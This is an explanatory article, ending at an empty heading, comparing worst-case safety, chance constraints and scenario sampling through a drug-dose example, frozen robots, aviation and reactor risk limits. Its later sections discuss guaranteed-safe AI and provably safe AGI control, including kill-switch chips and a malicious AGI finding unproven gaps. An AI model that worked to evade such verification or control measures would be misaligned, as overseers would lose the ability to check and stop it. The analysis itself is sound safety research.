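# Chance constraints and the scenario approach as alternatives to worst-case safety

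## Uncertain constraints and the do-nothing solution

People often have to make a decision safe without knowing some fact that its safety depends on. An engineer sizes a bridge before anyone knows the heaviest load that will cross it, and a doctor prescribes a drug before seeing how strongly the patient reacts. In mathematical optimization, this kind of safety requirement is called an uncertain constraint. Worst-case analysis, which goes back to the decision theory of the 1950s, requires safety in every possible case. A chance constraint, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced in 1959, instead allows a small, stated probability of failure. The scenario approach, which control engineers have developed since the mid-2000s, tests a decision against a finite random sample of cases and uses the results to bound the probability of failure. Researchers who want to prove that an AI system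 will do no harm face the same choice. If they require safety in every case and the list of possible cases is long enough, the only action that passes may be to do nothing.

### Three ways to write the requirement

Let $x$ be the decision, which may be a single action, a plan or the settings of a controller. Let $\delta$ be the uncertain quantity, which affects safety but is unknown to the decision-maker. A function $f(x,\delta)$ assigns a number to each pair. By convention, the pair is safe when $f(x,\delta) \le 0$ and unsafe otherwise.

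Such a function can encode a good deal of physics. Distance alone is a poor test of safety, because a robot may be some distance from an obstacle and still be moving too fast to avoid it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) instead uses a function whose sign separates the states from which the robot can continue safely from those in which a collision is unavoidable under the assumed models.

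The decision-maker also has a goal, here a cost $c(x)$ to keep as low as possible. The worst-case, or robust, version of the problem fixes an uncertainty set $\Delta$, the values of $\delta$ against which the decision must protect, and requires safety for all of them:

$$\min_x\; c(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x,\delta)\le 0\ \text{ for every }\delta\in\Delta .$$

A chance constraint needs a probability distribution for $\delta$ as well. The violation probability $V(x)$ is the probability that a new draw of $\delta$ makes decision $x$ unsafe, and the constraint keeps it at or below a chosen risk level $\varepsilon$:

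$$V(x)=\mathbb{P}\{\delta : f(x,\delta)>0\}\le\varepsilon .$$

Some papers, including *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), express the same condition by requiring that $f(x,\delta)\le 0$ hold with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

The scenario program drops the probability from the formula. The decision-maker draws $N$ independent values of $\delta$, called scenarios, and imposes each one as an ordinary constraint:

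$$\min_x\; c(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x,\delta^{(i)})\le 0,\quad i=1,\dots,N .$$

When a controller plans several steps ahead, one scenario can be a sampled sequence of disturbances over the planning period rather than a single number.

In *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, Calafiore (2016) writes the worst-case, chance-constrained and scenario problems in one notation and places scenario design "somewhere in between" the other two. The $N$ sampled constraints are a subset of the worst-case constraints, and removing constraints can never raise the minimum objective value, so the scenario problem's minimum is no higher than the worst-case minimum. With high probability, it is higher than the minimum of a suitable chance-constrained problem. Calafiore adds that chance-constrained problems are hard to solve in general, perhaps harder than worst-case ones, which is a large part of the appeal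 of sampling.

According to *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), using very many scenarios produces a solution that satisfies the constraints for almost every value of $\delta$ but is far more cautious than the risk level requires, while using too few may produce one that violates the chance constraint.

### A dose for an unknown patient

Suppose an automated system sets the dose $x$ of a drug for a patient whose sensitivity $\delta$ nobody has measured. Both are nonnegative numbers. The benefit grows with the dose, so the system should choose the largest $x$ that the safety rule allows. Harm occurs when $x\delta$ exceeds 1, so $f(x,\delta)=x\delta-1$. The best safe dose would be 1 if the sensitivity were known to be 1, and 0.25 if it were known to be 4.

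Now let $\delta$ be unknown but at most $D$. The worst-case constraint requires $x\delta\le 1$ for every $\delta$ from 0 to $D$. The product is largest at $\delta=D$, so this infinite list of constraints collapses into the single condition $xD\le 1$, and the answer is

$$x=\frac{1}{D}.$$

The dose depends entirely on $D$, the edge of the set. With $D=2$ the dose is 0.5, and with $D=10$ it is 0.1. If a modeller then raises $D$ to 1,000 to account for a rare metabolic disorder, every patient's dose falls by another factor of 100, to 0.001. The constraint contains no probabilities, so the dose is the same whether the disorder affects one patient in fifty or one in a billion.

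Suppose finally that the modeller cannot justify any upper limit on sensitivity. For any positive dose $x$, the set then contains a patient with sensitivity $2/x$, for whom $x\delta=2$ and the dose is unsafe. Only $x=0$ is safe for every patient, since $f(0,\delta)=-1$ for every $\delta$. This is the do-nothing solution, the inactive or trivial decision that remains when a constraint rules out every useful one. It can also arise in realistic models, because the log-normal distribution, which is often used to describe biological quantities that vary between people, has no upper limit. Requiring safety for every value it permits therefore leaves only $x=0$.

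In clinical trials, the do-nothing solution is sometimes literally a dose of zero. The protocol of one brain-tumour trial, *Phase I/IIa study of intratumoral/intracerebral or intravenous/intracerebral administration of Parvovirus H-1 (ParvOryx)*, ends the trial early if the calculated maximum tolerated dose is ever "dose 0", with the result that no safe dose could be established. That is a good finding for an experiment, but a failure for a system meant to treat people.

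Early cancer trials could hardly use a worst-case rule, since they look for the dose that causes unacceptable toxicity in a target share of patients. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, simulated trials in which that share was one third. In the design they examined, the next patient receives the dose whose probability of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose, given the data so far, equals a preset bound. The original version in their comparison used a bound of 0.25, which treats an overdose as $(1-0.25)/0.25=3$ times as bad as an underdose of the same size. Under a worst-case rule, by contrast, no gain in benefit can justify a breach in even one admitted case.

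### Frozen robots

Robots that move among people face a version of the same problem, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. As Trautman (2013) describes it in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, once the surroundings are complex enough, the planning software classes every forward path as unsafe and the robot stops, although a feasible path typically exists. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) identifies one cause as "uncertainty explosion", in which the planner makes an overly conservative prediction for each nearby pedestrian. Together these predictions block every possible movement, even if no single pedestrian is very unpredictable.

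Trautman argues that planners freeze because they leave out cooperation, and that uncertainty about each individual has little to do with it. Pedestrians make room for a robot that moves towards them, so their paths depend on what the robot does. A planner that forecasts each person perfectly but doesn't model this cooperation can still freeze. To test the idea, Trautman collected data on 488 runs in a university dining hall at peak hours. A state-of-the-art planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the better of two cooperative planners.

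A do-nothing solution may mean that the safety rule is too strict, but it may also mean that the model omits something, in this case that $\delta$ responds to $x$. A better model can then restore useful action without anyone accepting more risk. In the dose example, the equivalent would be a blood test that brings $D$ down from 1,000 to 2.

### When inaction harms

A dose of zero satisfies the constraint in the dose example only because the constraint counts one kind of harm. With insulin, both too much and too little can be dangerous. Too much causes severe hypoglycaemia, blood sugar so low that it can bring on convulsions, coma and death. *Severe Hypoglycemia* (Urakami, 2020) reviews pumps that suspend insulin delivery when a sensor detects or predicts low blood sugar. This do-nothing solution is useful only for a while, because a patient without insulin may develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous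 build-up of acids in the blood. Under a British hospital guideline, *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, staff remove the pump from an incapacitated patient whose blood sugar stays low, then restart insulin once the level is normal.

Suppose the untreated disease harms anyone who gets less than a minimum dose $m$. This adds a second constraint, so the system must satisfy $x\ge m$ as well as $x\delta\le 1$ for every $\delta$ up to $D$. Both can hold only if $m\le 1/D$, so widening the uncertainty set can now make the problem unsolvable, where before it only made the answer useless. With $m=0.2$, no dose is admissible once $D$ exceeds 5.

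### Guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems that carry a quantitative guarantee of safety, in contrast to systems that developers have merely tested. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the family its name and describe it in three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world.
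- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces an auditable guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

In the notation above, the world model gives the possible values of $\delta$ and their consequences, the specification defines what counts as safe, and the verifier checks the inequality for a proposed $x$. One of the paper's examples, a medical agent that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatment, is similar to the dosing system. Its world model covers the human body and environmental factors.

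This scheme does not require a worst-case rule. The guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets the specification or an upper bound on the probability that it fails to, and the formal definition even lets the world model return a set of probability distributions. What the world model has to cover is what pushes towards large uncertainty sets. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to include all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate them conservatively, which means including possibilities that may never occur so as not to leave out one that does. In the dose example, this means moving $D$ outwards when in doubt.

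Including people makes the sets larger still. A model of human behaviour that was both accurate and interpretable would amount to a general AI, so the paper suggests that the modeller instead list a set of possible behaviours for each person, without necessarily attaching probabilities to them, and that the verifier check the specification for every combination. Ten possible behaviours for each of twenty people make $10^{20}$ combinations. A clever proof can cover many cases at once, so the number of combinations is perhaps a smaller difficulty than finding a single decision that is safe in all of them. If the list for a patient includes swallowing a month's tablets in one evening, a medical agent under a worst-case rule may be unable to prescribe anything.

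The paper also ranks approaches to world modelling by how much safety they would give if they worked. The top approach uses no world model to narrow the possibilities, so the specification must hold in every possible world. The uncertainty set then contains all of those worlds, which is close to the dose example with no limit on $\delta$. The paper suggests that such rigour may suit an AI's sensors but is out of reach for social phenomena.

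Whether doing nothing counts as safe depends on how the specification defines harm. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, offers this example of a specification:

$$\mathbb{P}\{\text{the AI's control harms someone whom its inaction would not have harmed}\}<10^{-4}.$$

If the AI does nothing, the event has probability zero, because it would require the same person to be both harmed and unharmed by the same inaction. Doing nothing therefore always satisfies the constraint, which keeps the problem solvable, but the constraint never counts a patient who dies for lack of treatment. The programme has since shifted its focus towards verification tools and the resilience of society, but *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the second version of the thesis, still uses a bound relative to doing nothing as its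 example.

An appendix to the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues measures harm differently, against a default level of well-being for the situation. An action causes harm if its outcome is below the default and some alternative would have led to a better one. If the default for a diabetic patient is ordinary care, then withholding insulin is harm, and $x=0$ can fail. Similarly, the paper notes that switching off the controller of a moving self-driving car is not safe, so a guaranteed-safe system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

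### Four positions

The worst-case rule requires safety for every value of $\delta$ that the world model admits, even if doing nothing is the only decision that passes. A chance constraint allows a violation probability of up to $\varepsilon$ so that the system can make decisions that do some good. The scenario approach is meant to certify such a bound from sampled cases, without requiring knowledge of the distribution behind them. A fourth option is to require the bound to hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set, a collection of distributions any of which might be the true one. Dalrymple leans this way, preferring a probability bound that holds across an infinite family of plausible starting conditions.

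## The case for requiring safety in every admitted case

Defenders of the worst-case rule begin with constraints that a decision must never break, even slightly. A bridge is a standard example, because small changes in the forces on it can cause violent displacements. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1999), in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call these hard constraints. They assume no probabilities for the data, or even that a random process produced it.

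### Guarantees without probabilities

Worst-case safety doesn't require probabilities, which is an advantage when nobody knows them. A doctor may be confident that no patient's sensitivity exceeds 10 without having any idea what share of patients lies between 5 and 10, and the limit of 10 is enough to set the worst-case dose. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, argue that the range of possible values is usually much easier to name than their distribution, which can take an astronomical number of observations to estimate when many quantities vary at once. They also doubt that a probability always means much to the person who bears the risk. Someone who plays a lottery every week for decades can expect to see the long-run frequencies, but nobody can expect that from the "pension fund lottery", which each person plays only once.

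When a decision recurs, small risks add up. If each decision has an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 decisions is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. A worst-case guarantee rules out violations in all 1,000 decisions as long as $\delta$ stays inside the uncertainty set every time, although more decisions also mean more chances for $\delta$ to leave the set.

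The argument is strongest when an adversary chooses $\delta$. Suppose a program crashes on one of the $2^{64}$ 64-bit inputs. A uniformly random input triggers the crash with probability about $5\times10^{-20}$, which would satisfy almost any chance constraint, but an attacker who finds the bad input can send it every time. The violation probability is defined for a $\delta$ drawn without regard to $x$, so it doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who studies $x$ before picking $\delta$, while the worst-case guarantee holds in both situations.

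### When no decision passes

Supporters of the worst-case rule can take a do-nothing solution to mean that nobody yet knows enough to act safely. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski made this more precise for linear problems. They proved that the worst-case problem has no solution if and only if at least one admitted case, taken alone, has no solution. The proof assumes that the unknown data in each constraint can take any of their values regardless of the data in the other constraints, and that all feasible decisions lie in a bounded region.

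In the dosing example, where the minimum effective dose is 0.2 and sensitivities go up to 6, the patient with sensitivity 6 is one such case. Any dose above $1/6\approx0.167$ harms this patient, and any dose below 0.2 fails to treat the disease. Even a doctor who knew the sensitivity exactly would have no safe and effective dose to give, so the sensible responses are to rule the case out with a test or to look for another drug.

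When constraints share unknown data, the worst-case problem can fail even though every single case has a solution. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an example with one unknown number $a$ between 0.5 and 1.5. The decision-maker must choose nonnegative $x_1$ and $x_2$ that add up to 1 and satisfy

$$a x_1+x_2\ge 1,\qquad x_1+(2-a)x_2\ge 1 .$$

The choice $(1,0)$ works if $a$ is at least 1, and $(0,1)$ works if $a$ is at most 1, but no single choice works for both $a=0.5$ and $a=1.5$. Measuring $a$ before choosing solves the problem. Ben-Tal and colleagues develop an "adjustable" form of robust optimization for such situations, which helps only if some decisions can wait until part of the data is known.

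### From Soyster to Ben-Tal and Nemirovski

Worst-case design has roots in control engineering. In the 1930s, Hendrik Bode and others developed the idea of a stability margin, the amount of extra feedback gain that would make a system such as an amplifier unstable. What is now called robust optimization began with a 1973 paper by A. L. Soyster on linear problems with uncertain coefficients. Soyster showed that, in the setting he studied, the worst-case problem is an ordinary linear program with every coefficient at its worst value at once. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe this as extremely conservative.

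Ben-Tal and colleagues know of only two publications on the subject in the following two decades. Around 1997 several groups independently revived the subject, among them Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, who argued for ellipsoidal uncertainty sets. An ellipsoid is a stretched ball, so it can leave out the corners where all the coefficients reach their extremes together. The worst-case problem then becomes a conic quadratic program, which computers can solve efficiently even at large scale.

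Part of the motivation was that ordinary optimization can produce fragile answers. Ben-Tal and colleagues took PILOT4, a standard test problem with 1,000 variables, and assumed that the uncertain coefficients in one constraint were accurate only to within 0.1%. At the computed optimum, errors that small could violate the constraint by as much as 450% of its required value. Random errors of the same size violated it about half the time, and the average violation was 125%. But guarding against 0.1% errors worsened the objective by less than 1% for every problem in the library that PILOT4 comes from, so a worst-case rule over a small uncertainty set need not lead to inaction.

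### A budget of uncertainty

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, let the modeller choose any level of protection between none and Soyster's. Consider a constraint $\sum_j a_jx_j\le b$ with $n$ uncertain coefficients. Write each coefficient as $a_j=\bar a_j+\hat a_j\delta_j$, where $\bar a_j$ is its expected value, $\hat a_j$ is its largest deviation and $\delta_j$ lies between $-1$ and 1. Full protection allows for every deviation at once:

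$$\sum_j \bar a_jx_j+\sum_j \hat a_j|x_j|\le b .$$

Bertsimas and Sim instead set a budget $\Gamma$ between 0 and $n$. For a whole number $\Gamma$, the decision must be safe whichever $\Gamma$ coefficients deviate fully:

$$\sum_j \bar a_jx_j+\max_{S:\,|S|=\Gamma}\ \sum_{j\in S}\hat a_j|x_j|\le b .$$

Suppose three coefficients could add up to 5, 3 and 2 to the left-hand side. A budget of 1 requires a safety margin of 5, a budget of 2 requires 8, and a budget of 3 requires 10, which gives full protection. With a fractional budget, one further coefficient deviates by the remaining fraction of its maximum, so $\Gamma=1.5$ requires $5+0.5\times 3=6.5$.

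The maximum runs over an enormous number of subsets when $n$ is large, but nobody has to list them. By linear programming duality, it equals

$$\min_{z,\,p\ge 0}\ \Gamma z+\sum_j p_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad z+p_j\ge \hat a_j|x_j|\ \text{ for every } j .$$

Adding these variables to the original problem gives another linear program, only moderately larger.

The budget also implies a bound on the violation probability if the $\delta_j$ are independent and symmetrically distributed around zero:

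$$V(x)\le \exp\!\left(-\frac{\Gamma^2}{2n}\right).$$

Ben-Tal and colleagues prove the same bound for deviations with mean zero, without assuming symmetry. To keep the bound at or below $\varepsilon$, the modeller needs $\Gamma$ to be at least $\sqrt{2n\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$. For $\varepsilon=1\%$, this means protecting against about 43 deviations out of 200, or 136 out of 2,000. With only five coefficients, the formula gives 6.8, which is more than five, so it allows no reduction from full protection.

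Bertsimas and Sim illustrate the loss from protection with a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable set from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit. Each item's weight may be off by up to 10%. Full protection reduces the best achievable value by 5.5%. With a budget of about 37, the reduction is 1.54%, and a sharper version of their bound shows that the violation probability is at most 0.57%. For the same budget, the simple exponential formula gives an upper bound of 3.4% on that probability.

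Even full protection gives up little here because no weight can be off by more than 10%. In the dosing example, moving $D$ from 2 to 1,000 cut the dose by a factor of 500. A budget would not have helped there, because it relies on many separate unknowns not all going wrong together, and the dose depends on only one unknown.

### The probability implied by a radius

An ellipsoidal set implies a probability bound in a similar way. Take the same constraint, but now let the deviations range over a ball of radius $\Omega$, so that $\sum_j\delta_j^2\le\Omega^2$. Since the $\hat a_j$ stretch the deviations by different amounts, the coefficients range over an ellipsoid. Let $s=\sqrt{\sum_j(\hat a_jx_j)^2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the deviations can add at most $\Omega s$ to the left-hand side, so the worst-case constraint is

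$$\sum_j\bar a_jx_j+\Omega s\le b .$$

Suppose that the $\delta_j$ are in fact random, independent, zero on average and never outside the range from $-1$ to 1. A decision that satisfies the constraint above can fail only if the random sum $\sum_j\hat a_jx_j\delta_j$ exceeds $\Omega s$. For variables of this kind, the expected value of $\exp(t\sum_j\hat a_jx_j\delta_j)$ is at most $\exp(t^2s^2/2)$ for every $t>0$. Markov's inequality then gives

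$$V(x)\le\exp\!\left(\frac{t^2s^2}{2}-t\,\Omega s\right),$$

and the best choice, $t=\Omega/s$, turns the right-hand side into $\exp(-\Omega^2/2)$.

Choosing the radius $\Omega$ therefore means choosing a risk level $\varepsilon$, with $\Omega=\sqrt{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$. Ben-Tal and colleagues calculate that a radius of 5.26 keeps the violation probability below $10^{-6}$ and a radius of 7.44 keeps it below $10^{-12}$. If 200 coefficients could each add 1 to the left-hand side, full protection would need a safety margin of 200, while the ball of radius 5.26 needs only $5.26\times\sqrt{200}\approx74$.

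Ben-Tal and colleagues point out that if each of the 200 deviations is either $-1$ or 1, every possible combination lies at distance $\sqrt{200}\approx14.1$ from the centre, well outside the ball. The decision is then safe with probability above $1-10^{-6}$ even though the uncertainty set contains none of the cases that can happen. This guarantee depends on the deviations being independent. If a common cause made all 200 equal, they would all be 1 with probability one half, and a decision with a margin of 74 would then fail.

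Nemirovski (2012), in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*, considers convex conditions that guarantee a chance constraint on a single linear inequality. Under mild regularity assumptions, every such condition is equivalent to a worst-case constraint over some uncertainty set. So a modeller who trims a worst-case set because its corners seem too unlikely is often imposing a chance constraint without specifying $\varepsilon$.

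### Who chooses the size of the set

Critics of the worst-case rule can therefore object that if $\Omega=5.26$ stands for a risk of one in a million, the modeller should say so and defend the number. They can object in the same way when a modeller leaves a rare metabolic disorder out of the range of sensitivities, because the finished set doesn't show why someone decided that these patients were too few to protect.

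Defenders can answer that others can audit a set without trusting anyone's distribution. If a modeller claims that a component's strength stays within 15% of its rated value, an inspector can compare this with physical limits and past measurements, and one reliable measurement outside the range refutes it. A claimed violation probability of $10^{-6}$ is much harder to check directly because, if it is accurate, a violation occurs only about once in a million trials.

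This answer works well for ranges with a physical meaning. It works much less well for the ball of radius 5.26, because an inspector who found every measurement outside the ball would learn nothing about whether the decision was safe. The inspector would have to examine the assumption of independence instead, which is a claim about the distribution. An audit also can't prove that a range is wide enough, because failing to find a case outside the range doesn't rule one out.

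### Proofs that cover every input

In software, the set of possible inputs is often known exactly, so none need to be excluded. Formal verification uses machine-checked proofs to show that a program meets its specification on every input. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes making this the basis for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), because no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Powerful hardware would run only proof-carrying code, meaning software that comes with a proof that it meets the required specifications. An untrusted AI could write both the code and the proof, since people would need to trust only the specification and the proof checker. The checker can be very small, and one existing checker is 300 lines of Python.

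Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that no weaker requirement is enough. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful and malicious AGI may find. This is correct for a fully specified computer with finitely many states. It is less certain for the physical world, where a proof may be missing only because the axioms are too weak to rule out something that cannot happen. Rejecting every action without a proof would then forbid some safe ones, much as an oversized uncertainty set does.

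Tegmark and Omohundro accept that nobody can yet write a formal specification for "don't drive humanity extinct", and they recommend starting with narrower properties:

- Nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials.
- An encrypted messaging system does not reveal its users' secrets.
- A chip operates only in permitted locations.
- A chip stops working when its supply of expiring digital tokens ends, which would give the issuer a kill switch.

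The first two are mainly properties of software and are the closest to existing practice. The two rules for chips also depend on physical assumptions, such as that an attacker cannot fool the location sensor. Tegmark and Omohundro list provably valid sensors as an unsolved problem. They expect that the verified systems will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify easily.

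The main obstacle used to be the labour of writing proofs by hand, which *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) explains kept verified software rare. AI agents are now taking over that work. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified programs for checking the answers of automated solvers, and one was as fast as the fastest unverified checker of its kind.

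The specifications remain a weak point, because a proof that covers every input can still miss a requirement that nobody wrote down. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote security software with proofs that ruled out memory errors and run-time faults, yet some defects survived. One encoder worked for only one set of parameters, and a procedure for deriving cryptographic keys passed every proof obligation despite a transposition error. Catching errors of this kind required weaker checks, such as test cases and human review of the specifications.

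Tegmark and Omohundro also call for methods of proving that undesirable outcomes have probabilities below specified limits, which would be a proved chance constraint.

### What a worst-case certificate guarantees

A worst-case certificate for a decision $x$ is the statement

$$\text{if }\delta\in\Delta,\ \text{ then } f(x,\delta)\le 0 .$$

The worst-case guarantee applies to the real system only if $f$ describes that system correctly and includes the harms that matter. It does not cover values of $\delta$ outside $\Delta$. Ben-Tal and colleagues give the example of a design that will certainly survive if the unknown parameters stay within 15% of their nominal values, although "we may die" at 15.1%. Someone worried about 15.1% can widen the set to 30% and check whether any decision is still safe throughout it, just as a civil engineer makes a bar 1.2 or 1.5 times as thick as the calculation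 requires. Ben-Tal and colleagues also describe a variant that limits how quickly violations may grow as $\delta$ moves away from the set.

Turning the certificate into a bound on risk takes one more number. A violation can occur only when $\delta$ falls outside the set, so

$$V(x)\le\mathbb{P}\{\delta\notin\Delta\}.$$

The certificate contains no estimate of the probability on the right. Estimating it requires knowledge of the distribution of $\delta$, if $\delta$ has one, and the worst-case rule was designed not to need that knowledge.

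## The case for limiting the probability of violation

*Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) addresses industrial planning, where a company must choose rules for a series of decisions before it knows the conditions it will face. A manufacturer that insisted on meeting every possible level of demand would need unlimited stock, so it is more natural to limit how often the stock runs out. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) reports that under certain conditions such a problem has a deterministic equivalent, an ordinary optimization problem with no random quantities.

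Supporters of chance constraints point out that engineers already work to stated failure rates. They also object that when a safety rule doesn't account for likelihood, the least likely case can determine the whole design.

### Failure rates that engineers accept

Structural engineers require failure probabilities below $10^{-4}$ for critical infrastructure, according to *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Choi, Deo and colleagues, 2026). The target for power grids is a probability of roughly $10^{-4}$ that supply falls short of demand, which as a share of time is about 53 minutes a year.

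Aviation's best-known safety limit, $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for each type of catastrophic system failure, goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so they allowed $10^{-7}$ per hour for all such failures together. Checking the total directly was impractical, so they assumed at most 100 ways the systems could fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the total.

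The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), still limits the probability of each catastrophic failure condition to about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. The limit is about $10^{-7}$ for failures that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and about $10^{-5}$ for those that could cause lesser injuries.

The FAA doesn't rely on these numbers alone. With narrow exceptions, it allows no single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure, which amounts to a worst-case rule for single failures. Analysts should usually assign probability 1 to difficult conditions that the aircraft is designed for, such as flying in cloud. The agency also considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to errors by pilots and mechanics. Aviation therefore supports using chance constraints for hazards with good failure statistics, but is weaker evidence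 for using them on human behaviour.

For changes to existing US reactors, NRC (1997), a Nuclear Regulatory Commission paper, gives proposed limits of $10^{-4}$ per reactor-year for core damage and $10^{-5}$ for a large early release of radioactivity. If 100 reactors all ran at the first limit, one core would be damaged per century on average. A newer, optional licensing route takes a "risk-informed" approach and has been in force since April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. *Part 53*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, objects that the route sets no single standard for what counts as safe enough.

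In 1981, *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compared chance constraints with recourse models, which put a cost on the corrective action that follows a shortfall. It found little evidence that people applied chance constraints with the necessary care, and judged the method seriously deficient for modelling. But a recourse model needs a price for every failure, and a regulator may find it easier to get agreement on a tolerable rate of plane crashes than on the price of a crash.

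### When the least likely case decides

In the dosing example, one rare disorder cut the worst-case dose to 0.001 for everyone. Suppose every other patient has a sensitivity of at most 4. A chance constraint with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ still gives 0.001 if the disorder affects one patient in fifty, but allows a dose of 0.25 if it affects one in a billion. A patient with the disorder would then receive 250 times the safe amount. Supporters accept this because the worst-case dose would leave practically everyone else untreated.

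Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, show the same effect in a toy investment problem. An investor divides one dollar between cash, which earns nothing, and 64 risky assets with average profits of up to 10%. The investor wants the highest profit that the portfolio will reach with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. In the worst case, every risky asset loses nearly all its value, so an investor who plans for the worst case keeps the whole dollar in cash and is guaranteed a profit of zero. With an accepted risk of 5%, their method found a portfolio with a profit of 5.9%. At 0.5% and 0.1%, the profit was still 5.0% and 4.45%, so a very small risk captured most of the gain.

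### Light and heavy tails

The investor's result depends on how quickly extreme outcomes become rare. In the dosing example, a dose $x$ is unsafe when $\delta>1/x$, so

$$V(x)=\mathbb{P}\{\delta>1/x\}.$$

Suppose first that $\delta$ has an exponential distribution with mean 1, which means that $\mathbb{P}\{\delta>t\}=e^{-t}$. Then $V(x)=e^{-1/x}$, and the largest dose with $V(x)\le\varepsilon$ is

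$$x=\frac{1}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)} .$$

$\delta$ has no upper limit here, so the worst-case dose is zero. The chance constraint gives a dose of 0.217 at $\varepsilon=10^{-2}$ and 0.048 at $\varepsilon=10^{-9}$. Making the requirement ten million times stricter cuts the dose by a factor of only 4.5.

Now suppose that $\mathbb{P}\{\delta>t\}=1/t$ for $t\ge 1$, a power law. Then $V(x)=x$ for doses up to 1, and the largest permitted dose is

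$$x=\varepsilon .$$

At one in a billion, the dose is a billionth, which for any practical purpose is the do-nothing solution again.

Many distributions lie between these two or have lighter tails than the exponential. Choi and colleagues classify them by a tail index, which is larger when extremes become rare faster. It is 2 for the Gaussian and 1 for the exponential. The Weibull distribution with $\mathbb{P}\{\delta>t\}=\exp(-t^k)$ has tail index $k$, and the same calculation gives a dose of $(\ln(1/\varepsilon))^{-1/k}$. The power law falls outside this family.

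| Risk level $\varepsilon$ | Weibull, $k=2$ | Exponential | Weibull, $k=1/2$ | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.466 | 0.217 | 0.047 | 0.01 |
| One in a million | 0.269 | 0.072 | 0.0052 | 0.000001 |
| One in a billion | 0.220 | 0.048 | 0.0023 | 0.000000001 |

The table also shows when treatment is possible. If the disease harms anyone who gets a dose below 0.2, the exponential case has an acceptable dose at $\varepsilon=1\%$, where the limit is 0.217, but not at one in a million. The strictest risk level that still permits treatment is $e^{-1/0.2}=e^{-5}$, or about 0.67%. A doctor, patient or regulator can then debate whether a 0.67% risk is worth taking, whereas the worst-case approach rules out every dose and leaves them no risk level to debate.

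### One requirement or many

Most real systems have several safety requirements, $f_1(x,\delta)\le0$ up to $f_m(x,\delta)\le0$. Individual chance constraints limit the violation probability of each one separately:

$$\mathbb{P}\{f_i(x,\delta)>0\}\le\varepsilon_i\quad\text{for each } i .$$

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong:

$$\mathbb{P}\{f_i(x,\delta)>0\ \text{for at least one } i\}\le\varepsilon .$$

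The joint form is the same as a single constraint on the largest of the $f_i$. Miller and Wagner studied it in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965).

If ten requirements each fail 1% of the time, the probability that at least one fails ranges from 1%, if they always fail together, to 10%, if no two fail at once. If they fail independently, it is $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. Modellers often constrain each requirement individually because this is easier to compute, but *Chance constrained optimization of energy intensive production as beneficial power units* (2025) points out that doing so relaxes the problem.

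The union bound links the two forms. The probability that at least one event happens is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities:

$$\mathbb{P}\{f_i(x,\delta)>0\ \text{for at least one } i\}\le\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb{P}\{f_i(x,\delta)>0\} .$$

Individual constraints therefore guarantee the joint one if $\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_m\le\varepsilon$. The simplest choice is $\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon/m$, as the British regulators chose when they divided $10^{-7}$ by 100. This can be too cautious. If a total of 1% is split equally over ten requirements that always fail together, the real risk is at most 0.1%.

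The union bound also addresses the worry that small risks add up over repeated decisions. To keep the total risk over 1,000 doses below 1%, it's enough to use $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ for each, whether or not the violations are independent. This lowers the dose from 0.217 to 0.087 in the exponential case and from 0.01 to 0.00001 under the power law.

### The Gaussian case

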